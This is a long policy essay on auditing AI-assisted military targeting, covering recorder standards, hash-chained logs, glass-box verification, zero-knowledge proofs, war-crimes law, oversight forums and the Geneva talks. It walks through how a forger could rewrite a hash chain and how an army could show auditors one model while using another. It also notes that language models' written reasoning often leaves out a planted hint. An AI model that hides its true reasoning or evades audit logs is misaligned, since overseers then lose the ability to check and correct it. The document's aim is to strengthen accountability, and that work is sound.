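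*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had already built and tested recorders for two small robots. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Each recorder must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, which most military proposals don't require.

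Two features of the draft would be weaknesses in a weapon. The field for the robot's decision and its reason is optional, and new entries overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives typical limits of 17 to 25 hours for existing flight recorders and as little as 30 seconds for recorders in cars. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so a 25-hour recorder would have lost the period in which the battery's clock began to drift.

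The draft also includes a checksum with each entry, a short code computed from the text, but it is a kind that reliably detects only accidental damage. Someone who alters an entry on purpose can compute a matching checksum for the new version. That may not matter in a robotics laboratory, but a command under investigation for killing civilians has a motive to alter the file.

### A chain of three entries

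A cryptographic hash function computes a code, called a digest, from any file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a digest of 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different digest, and the function is designed so that nobody can construct another file with the same digest.

In a hash chain, each entry also contains the digest of the entry before it:

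digest of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n* + digest of entry *n* − 1).

Here is a chain for Major Holt's approval, with invented digests cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:40, alert: use last verified in 2019 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:41, Major Holt dismisses the alert | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 09:42, Major Holt approves the strike | b94a | 20d7 |

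If a staff officer later changes "2019" to "2026" in entry 1, the entry's digest changes from 7c1e to, say, 5f08. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so a program that checks the chain finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 contains b94a and no earlier entry has that digest.

A more careful forger would put 5f08 into entry 2, recompute its digest, put that into entry 3 and recompute again. If he controls the whole file, this takes a fraction of a second and leaves a consistent chain. The only trace is that the last digest is no longer 20d7. He could also delete entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. Ojewale and colleagues, whose software uses a chain like this, write that checking it confirms that nobody has altered or cut short the trail, but this is true only if someone keeps a copy of the latest digest where the forger can't change it.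 They suggest strengthening the log with outside time-stamping, which should be compulsory for a military log.

A chain cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it, so the wrong label on the Minab school would have passed every check. If the analyst who changed the expected deaths from 3 to 1 invented the new figure, the chain will preserve it.

A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. A colonel might phone Major Holt and tell her to stop asking questions, or an analyst might enter a doubt in a tool that doesn't feed the log, as happened at Minab. Other records can expose some omissions, though a missile count won't reveal a phone call. If the armoury issued 200 missiles, 12 came back and the log contains 185 launches, an inspector should ask about the other three.

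### The glass box

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) identifies who might hold an outside copy of the records. It argues for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Such a treaty is hard to verify by inspection because the same drone can be either, depending on its software. Armies would not let foreigners inspect the code, and could load a different version after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking after each attack whether a person was in control.

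In their scheme, the control station records the video and data that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording. A separate device, called a glass box because its design is public, stores only the recording's digest and the time of the order to fire. A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fired. An international inspectorate regularly collects the digests. If it later suspects that a machine acted alone, it asks for the original recording and computes the digest again. A match proves that nobody has altered the recording since the first digest was computed. The recorded time of the order must also be earlier than the time of the shot.

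Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the inspectorate would wait until the recording was no longer useful to an enemy, perhaps months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those with a reaction too fast for a person. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record their remote attacks. He admits that researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat.

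If a state refused to hand over the recording, the digest would prove only that a recording existed. The scheme is also better at showing that a person gave the order than that she thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem and wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine assessment. Hardly any decision-support system could meet that condition, because these systems are built to provide machine assessments. Still, a video of the screen and the operator's hands would be excellent evidence in cases where the operator approved a target in twenty seconds.

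The inspectorate is the least realistic part. AMC Insights (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements operate with no oversight, and that verified compliance has been declining for thirty years. But the method doesn't need a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the digests as a confidence-building measure. A national audit office could do the same for its country's army. It would need little more than a secure computer, because the digests themselves reveal nothing about the attacks.

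### Proving that a secret rule was followed

A digest can also commit an army to a rule list before the army discloses it. If an inspector receives the digest in March and the list in October, she can check that the list hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment. When the secret has few possible values, the army adds a long random number before computing the digest. Otherwise, an enemy who intercepted the digest of a two-decimal threshold between 0.01 and 1.00 could compute the digests of all hundred possibilities and see which one matched.

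Commitments still require the army to show the inspector the list eventually. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the army convince the inspector that a statement about the list is true without revealing anything else.

In a classic illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that they differ without saying which is which. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again, and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

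For software, the army would prove a statement of the form

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

Here *C* is the calculation, *x* is what the inspector knows, *w* is what stays secret and *y* is the result. For the walled building, *x* could include the digests of the approved model and the satellite image, and the rule that the score must reach 0.80. The model's weights and the image itself would be *w*, and *y* would be "pass". A program rewrites the calculation as a very long series of additions and multiplications and commits to every intermediate value. Checks at a few unpredictable points would almost certainly expose a false calculation, so the inspector doesn't need to repeat the whole calculation.

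Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall that Volkswagen programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An army could likewise show auditors one model and use another, and logs would not rule this out. A proof tied to the approved model's digest would show which model produced a particular nomination.

Researchers have demonstrated the technique on real civilian models. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, which can prove facts about a model's training and data while keeping both secret. Its designers applied it to a recommendation model and to MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, compared with some 50 million in the radar network described earlier. Researchers have also published methods for language models, but proofs require far more computing than running the model, so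 some newer systems prove only a random sample of outputs. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand. Full proofs are therefore much better suited to an inquiry into a single strike than to continuous checking of a system that scores a million people.

The proof covers only the calculation. It can show that the approved model gave this image a score of 0.87, but not that the image shows the right building or that the building contains weapons. It also cannot show that the rule the software followed was lawful, so Arkin's exemption for strikes of the highest military necessity would pass too.

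### What the records cost

Storage is a weak excuse for keeping no record of strikes. Suppose each of the 2,000 targets in the opening campaign against Iran came with ten minutes of video of the screen and ten of the operator's hands. At 37.5 megabytes a minute, which is decent quality, that makes

2,000 × 20 × 37.5 = 1,500,000 megabytes,

or 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping every hour of drone footage that a model has ever analysed is another matter. An army could keep the full inputs for nominated targets and a random sample of the rest.

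Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack send their data to the control station before they strike. This requires a working radio link, so an enemy who jams the link also keeps the station from receiving the evidence.

An enemy might capture the records, and a full file could identify an informant, an officer and the weak points of a classifier. This is a reason to keep only digests near the front and move the encrypted originals to the rear, as the Navy in effect did when it sent the Vincennes tapes to Virginia. But a central archive becomes a target for hackers, and it holds the phone records of many people who were never combatants. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and recording everyone who reads the log.

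People will also change their behaviour when their decisions are recorded. An officer who knows that her name will be logged if she dismisses an alert may read it first, which would be an improvement. She may also start settling doubtful cases by phone to keep them off the record, and pasting the same justification about military advantage under every approval. Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger, and Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether the prospect of an audit changes what people do.

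Automatic records of clicks and times are harder to embellish than written reasons, but they contain less information, so it helps to compare the two. If an inspector finds the same paragraph under 300 approvals, each entered within seconds of the file being opened, the unit is probably approving targets without properly reviewing them.

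## Who can demand an account, and under what law

An inspector who finds the same paragraph under 300 approvals can make the unit's commander explain it only if a law or an order gives her that power. Armed forces answer to many forums, from their own commanders to international courts. The institution being examined runs most of the forums that have good access to the evidence, and the more independent forums usually have less access to it.

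### Legal duties that need a reconstructable decision

International humanitarian law does not expressly require armies to log their targeting decisions. But some of its duties are very hard to enforce unless someone can work out afterwards what the attackers knew and did.

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the duty to take precautions. It binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which may include people other than the officer who gives the final approval, such as an officer who lowered a threshold weeks earlier. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

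Feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. In hindsight, the destruction was unnecessary. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could justify his decision.

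Judges can apply this standard only if they know how things appeared to the accused. For an officer using Maven, that includes the score, the date of the image and any alert on her screen. Without a record of these, both she and the prosecutor will struggle to show whether her account is true.

Article 36 of the same Protocol requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States need not publish these reviews or let outsiders take part. Whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets is unsettled, although "means or method of warfare" is arguably broad enough to include it. Retraining a system after its review can make the review out of date.

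The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and bring them before a court. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must investigate all war crimes their forces may have committed. A civilian death alone doesn't trigger a criminal investigation, because there must be some ground for suspecting a crime. Poor records can hide that ground. If the records don't show that an officer dismissed an alert, for example, the death looks like an accident and no criminal investigation starts.

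Good records can also protect an officer. In September 2009, a German colonel ordered US aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed many civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed the case because they concluded that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found the prosecutors' investigation adequate, partly because radio recordings and infrared images from the aircraft supported the colonel's account.

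### The accountability gap and Heller's reply

Suppose the walled building that Major Holt approved as a target was a home, and the strike killed 12 people. A prosecutor questions everyone involved. Holt believed the building was a weapons store. The analyst trusted an informant, and the officer who set the threshold thought 0.80 was cautious. The engineers had tested the classifier in good faith and did not know that it mistook high garden walls for those of a depot.

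The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. If an AI system's error leads people to attack civilians without meaning to or knowing it, the system's opacity strengthens their defence, because each of them can truthfully say that they could not see the error. The result is an accountability gap, in which no individual is criminally responsible for a death that might have been a war crime if somebody had known the facts. The gap is narrower in courts that accept recklessness as sufficient, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did.

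The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replied in a 2023 article that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter and shoots him has not committed a war crime either. According to Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Heller thinks gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He also expects these weapons to be more accurate than people, since they do not panic or seek revenge.

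Bo accepts that the human gap exists but not that anyone has to tolerate it. She also doubts that the two gaps can be compared cleanly. There are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so a claim that machines do better has no baseline. Most military AI also works with people, whose errors are hard to separate from the machine's. In Holt's case, the classifier misread a wall, the informant seemed to confirm the result, and Holt trusted them. Counting this as either a machine error or a human error would leave out much of what happened. Bo therefore wants the law to deal with errors of the whole system, which would mean rethinking the main elements of responsibility for war crimes.

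Heller is right that criminal law should not punish Holt for a single honest accident merely because a computer was involved. His comparison is weaker for repeated errors. Suppose 1,000 soldiers judge ten buildings each, and a classifier judges 10,000. At a 1 percent error rate, the soldiers make 100 errors in total, and so does the classifier. The soldiers' mistakes probably have many unrelated causes, while many of the classifier's may come from the same confusion about garden walls. If an investigator discovers the shared cause after the fifth strike and warns the command, anyone who keeps using the software unchanged can no longer plead ignorance.

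Software could therefore leave a smaller accountability gap than soldiers do, if someone keeps and examines records. Otherwise, the command can honestly describe the hundredth error the same way it described the first.

*War-Algorithm Accountability*, a 2016 report from Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, sets out a scheme of accountability that extends beyond criminal trials. It defines a war algorithm as any algorithm that is written in computer code, works through a constructed system and can operate in relation to armed conflict. This definition covers Maven and Lavender as well as an armed drone.

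The Harvard report discusses individual criminal responsibility and two alternatives. One is state responsibility, under which a state must answer for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. The other is what the report calls "scrutiny governance", which includes monitoring, regulation and technical design that makes a system easier to examine. Neither requires proof that Major Holt had a guilty mind, but state responsibility still depends on someone being able to hold the state to account.

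### What each forum can see and impose

The powers below are mainly those of American institutions, since the US military's use of AI in Iran is the best-documented current case.

| Forum | What it may see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | All logs and every officer involved | Reprimand, removal from command, referral for trial, an immediate halt to using the software |
| Weapons reviewers | Designs and test results | Refusal or conditions before the military fields a system |
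| Inspector general | Most Pentagon records | Published or classified findings, recommendations |
| Congress | Reports, briefings, documents under subpoena | New laws, limits on spending |
| Courts | Evidence that a judge orders, subject to secrecy claims | Conviction, compensation |
| International bodies | Witnesses, open sources, whatever states provide | Findings; in a few courts, binding judgments |
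| The public | Publications, leaks, released records | Political pressure |

A commander can get the logs and stop the use of a faulty classifier within a day, faster than any other forum can act. But the commander may have approved the strike or set the tempo that made checking impossible. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, which gives them a reason to investigate but also a reason not to find a crime they should have prevented.

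Weapons reviewers can stop a flawed system before it is fielded, but they do not review individual strikes. Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a working group and a decision flowchart for officials but imposed no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

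The Pentagon's inspector general is the nearest American equivalent of the investigator in the warehouse example, because the office has both access and some independence. Inspectors can obtain classified records and subpoena documents from contractors. The secretary of defense can cite national security to block an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be notified. The inspector general can recommend that a command raise a threshold but cannot order it to.

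Independence also depends on job security. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration dismissed inspectors general. Her sources were more than a dozen current and former national security personnel.

Congress has the greatest power over the military because it can refuse to fund a system, but its members have to know what to ask for. The Pentagon must report some information without being asked. The defence act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision covers software that recommends targets to people, so the committees may learn nothing about Maven from these reports.

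American courts seldom rule on the facts of a military strike. In 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the government had been right about the factory, because it considered the president's choice of a military target a political question. A family from Minab would probably face the same obstacle before a court considered the role of software.

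Military courts can try soldiers only if the chain of command sends them a case. The International Criminal Court can convict individuals, but neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so it could not try American officers over Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction. UN investigators can publish findings without anyone's permission, but they cannot compel a government to hand over its logs.

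Members of the public can request records under freedom-of-information law, but the government can withhold properly classified ones. The public can still have a good deal of influence if journalists find evidence and someone in office cares about the result, but neither is guaranteed.

### What policies say about auditability

Forums inside the Pentagon can at least cite written commitments. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that the military's AI should be "traceable". The board wanted technical experts to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The Pentagon adopted this principle in February 2020 but changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel".

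The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The original 2012 directive had no such clause. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who annotated the text, connects the addition to the spread of deep learning, whose systems are often opaque and hard to explain.

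NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". It mentions review methods, sources and procedures as ways to achieve this, along with checks at NATO or national level. The strategy's 2024 revision kept the principles. Britain's defence ministry published its own principles in 2022. Under one, "understanding", AI-enabled systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Another requires clear human responsibility. Neither British principle mentions traceability or audit.

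Most of these commitments concern how engineers build a system. A contractor could satisfy the wording of the American principle by thoroughly documenting its training data and design, and still sell a system that keeps no record of why an officer approved a particular building as a target. The phrase "relevant personnel" is also vague. It clearly includes operators and testers and might include an inspector general, but it is unlikely to include a judge or the father of a child killed in a strike.

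The American directive is also limited to weapons. Maven, the system that reportedly recommended the Minab school as a target, does not fire weapons and fits the directive's categories poorly, so the auditability clause may not apply to it. The Pentagon's general AI principles do apply to such software, but they are much less specific.

The clause may be changing. The update the president ordered in June was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the requirement for auditable technology has survived. Anyone drafting a contract or a parliamentary question should check the current text rather than rely on the 2023 wording.

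### Scrutiny in Washington

Members of Congress have begun to ask about AI in targeting, though they don't always have much power to get answers. Senator Kaine's office wrote to the Pentagon about Minab in July. In September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held a hearing. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon or its suppliers: staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and two research institutes, and a university ethicist.

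In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described support this warning. But an outside expert can't tell Congress how long American officers spent on each target in Iran. The armed services committees could turn the testimony into a requirement to keep logs, but the commission couldn't, because it has no authority over legislation.

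*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The answers will be easier to check if members ask for numbers. An official can simply say yes when asked whether people remain in control, but would have to check the log, or admit that there isn't one, when asked how many nominations Maven made in the first week and how many of them officers rejected.

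The military has lost many of the people who could have asked such questions from inside. In 2022, the Pentagon launched a strategy to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing risks more closely before an attack. The Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and hired people such as Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist. Allam reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

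Current and former officials told her that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Nobody can test this claim, and some of these officials helped to build the programme. But mapping civilians around a target might reveal a school next to a naval base. The cuts also weakened accountability after strikes, because a specialist's earlier objection to a target is evidence that somebody knew of the risk.

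Suppliers can restrict inspection too. Under US procurement rules, the Pentagon normally buys commercial software under the licence that the vendor offers other customers, unless that licence breaks federal law or fails to meet the military's needs. A standard licence lets the customer use the program but may give no right to see the training data, keep an old version of the model or let an outside auditor test it. In *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon has been rapidly spending tens of billions of dollars on new technologies, and that military AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger lives and civil liberties.

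The Pentagon can negotiate for these rights, so most of the terms governing a particular system are in contracts that outsiders rarely see. Congress could make funding conditional on certain terms, such as a right for the inspector general to run test cases on any model that helps choose targets. Those tests would provide more useful evidence than further promises of transparency.

### Traceability in the Geneva talks

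A new government can change national policy, which is one reason many states want a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and decides by consensus. A group of government experts has drafted possible elements of an instrument, and its successive drafts differ greatly on traceability.

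The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, did not mention traceability, but it did address several of the legal duties described above. States would carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations and give operators understandable interfaces. They would also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that might have broken the law, which would leave each military to investigate itself.

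According to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), participants at an online consultation in January noticed that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March that nobody could adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities, and asked the group to restore the language.

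The July draft restored requirements for how these weapons operate. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) as requiring "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" and links it to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, since a commander who can't anticipate a weapon's effects can't direct them at a military target.

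The ICRC also wanted to restore a simpler rule, dropped from the draft, that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, so an investigator has to establish what it was doing at the moment of attack. With a tank, she can check most of what she needs from the weapon's target profile.

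On 3 September, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed concepts in humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. A transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that he added clarifications to meet this objection. He also softened another duty in the paragraph, so that states would have to ensure only that people could understand the weapons, not that they did.

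This objection has some force, because computer scientists disagree about what counts as an explanation, and a government may not want a court to decide that years later. But traceability is easier to define than explainability, because the drafters could list what a state must keep, such as the model version, the settings, the sensor data and the name of the commander responsible.

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had formally stopped the clock on the evening of the 4th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down", but notes that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. When the chair presented the agreed text, he highlighted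 a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but did not mention traceability.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia opposed new restrictions at the same meeting. Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

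Russia is right that the duty to take precautions already binds anyone who uses these weapons, but a rule on traceability would still add something, because existing law requires commanders to verify their targets but not to keep evidence that they did so. Tanks that are lawful targets now would remain so under such a rule. If autonomous weapons do cause less harm, the rule would also help Russia prove that. Türkiye's concern is easier to satisfy, since a state can keep a full record for its own investigators without giving other governments its source code.

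The states parties met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on the last day, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

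The experts have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide later whether it is binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, while 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss presidency called the result a significant step forward. The result keeps every major military power in the talks, but any one of them can still block a binding text in 2028.

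Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender and Maven, the systems behind the best-known cases. The December 2025 text defined such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Both systems give recommendations to people, and an officer's approval counts as intervention even if it takes only 20 seconds.

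## Whether commanders need explanations or only tested reliability

An officer's approval keeps Maven and Lavender outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that officer may have no idea how the software reached its recommendation. Carroll, in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, asks whether commanders can remain accountable in that position. Armed forces have promised that commanders will understand their AI systems, but Marijan notes a lack of clear guidelines on how much they need to understand. One serious answer is that they need to understand very little, provided somebody has tested the system properly.

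### The case for relying on tests

The argument has four steps:

1. To use a weapon responsibly, a commander must be able to foresee its effects.
2. Foresight depends on evidence of how the weapon performs, not on insight into its mechanism.
3. Testing can supply that evidence.
4. So a commander does not need an explanation of how the weapon works.

Almost everyone accepts that commanders must be able to predict what a system will do. The claim that they need not understand how it works is more surprising, but it has good precedents. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. A mortar crew may know nothing about the chemistry of propellant and still predict where a shell will land better than a chemist could. An army can also test a classifier on thousands of cases with known answers before fielding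 it, but it cannot test a new lieutenant that extensively.

If the argument is right, demanding explanations could lead to more deaths. Suppose an army can choose between a readable classifier that is wrong about 1 in 50 of the buildings it nominates and an opaque one that is wrong about 1 in 1,000. Over 2,000 nominations, the readable classifier makes about 40 mistakes and the opaque one about 2. If the tests are sound, an army that picks the readable classifier can explain why each building was nominated, but it risks attacking about 38 more buildings by mistake.

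The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood defends much, but not all, of this argument in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He begins with autonomous weapons that armies have used for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. Most of these weapons contain no AI, so there is nothing opaque to explain, and he writes that reliably predicting their behaviour "may suffice" for using them responsibly.

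He is more cautious about opaque AI. He concedes that no training can cover every angle, environment and type of weather, so these systems will sometimes surprise their users. But he doubts that explanations would help much when that happens. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If a person is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. He borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky is almost identical to a heat map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

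Wood would rather have soldiers work with an AI system the way a handler works with a military dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that Buddy knows is nearby and for something disgusting to roll in. He could describe the differences to a stranger, but "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general better than Wood does but still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood fears that armies given explanations would be tempted to skip this long familiarisation and let anyone with general training operate any system.

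He wants designers and troubleshooters to have as much explainable AI as possible. He also assumes that armies act in good faith, set their systems to err toward missing combatants rather than hitting civilians, and do not let the systems learn in the field. If the officer called B. described Lavender's thresholds correctly, they do not fit the assumption about cautious settings.

### What a test result cannot settle

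Wood's comparison with dogs depends on users finding out whether the system was right. Buddy's owner soon finds out whether there was food. An analyst who reviews target nominations may never learn whether the software identified a building correctly, because often nobody goes back to check. After a year she may know the software's screens very well without knowing when it is wrong. The vendor may also replace the model overnight, and her experience with the old one may not apply to the new one. Familiarity is a better safeguard for weapons whose results the crew can see, such as defences against incoming missiles.

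A good test result can also become obsolete when the terrain, the software or the enemy's tactics change. But even a perfect test would not identify which nominations are wrong. Suppose the software is right about 99 of every 100 buildings it nominates, and the officer receives 100 nominations with no other information. The test result supports all of them equally, including the one that is a family's home. To find the home, she needs evidence that distinguishes it from the other buildings, such as washing on the roof.

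A defender of the argument could point out that armies already accept known error rates, for example in artillery. But an artillery crew's error rate is how often its shells miss a target that somebody has identified, while the classifier's is how often the identification itself is wrong. The officer has a legal duty to verify the identification.

This objection doesn't show that she needs an explanation of the model. A fresh photograph of the roof would probably help her more.

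### Soldiers as black boxes

Another argument against demanding explanations is that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, collects some of the evidence. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. None of them mentioned the word pair as a reason, and some said they liked the box. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed the swap only 25 percent of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

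Kovite's military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to pass on a false warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov gave sensible reasons: the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, the warning system was new, its message had passed verification suspiciously quickly, and ground radars had not confirmed it. He also said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." She thinks the feeling probably influenced his decision more than the reasons did.

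Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a reserve Army lawyer, thinks AI that could explain itself would be an improvement on human reasoning, which is opaque and often biased. She cites the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. A member of the aircraft's crew had asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite believes a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning.

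That hope looks less secure now. When researchers plant a hint that changes a language model's answer, the model's written reasoning often omits the hint, much as the students omitted "ocean-moon". A model whose database listed the hospital as a Taliban compound could also repeat the same circular reasoning. Machines do have one advantage over the Kunduz crew, because an investigator can rerun them.

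The double-standard argument also conflates two meanings of "why". Asking a soldier why he fired can mean asking what happened in his brain, which he doesn't know, or what justified the shot. Petrov's reasons may not have caused his decision, but his superiors could check each of them, for instance by asking the radar operators. The reason given at Kunduz was bad, and someone listening could have noticed that and called off the attack. A score of 0.87 doesn't include a reason that a listener could challenge in this way.

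Investigators can also question people about what they knew, compare their answers with other witnesses' accounts, and recommend punishment. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues cite an Australian inquiry that reported in 2020 credible evidence that 25 members of the country's forces had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. They also describe the case of Alexander Blackman, a British marine who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Establishing that he knew what he was doing did not require an account of how his brain worked.

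Retraining a faulty model after an error may prevent another, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable. The people who chose and approved the model can still answer for the error. The psychology Kovite describes is a good reason to check their memories against recordings.

### Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Officers can rely on testing only if they trust each system about as much as its tests justify, and on explanations only if these help them notice mistakes. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term to mean that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

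People can rely heavily on a machine that has given them no reason to trust it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare, one with 135 students and one with 423 adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

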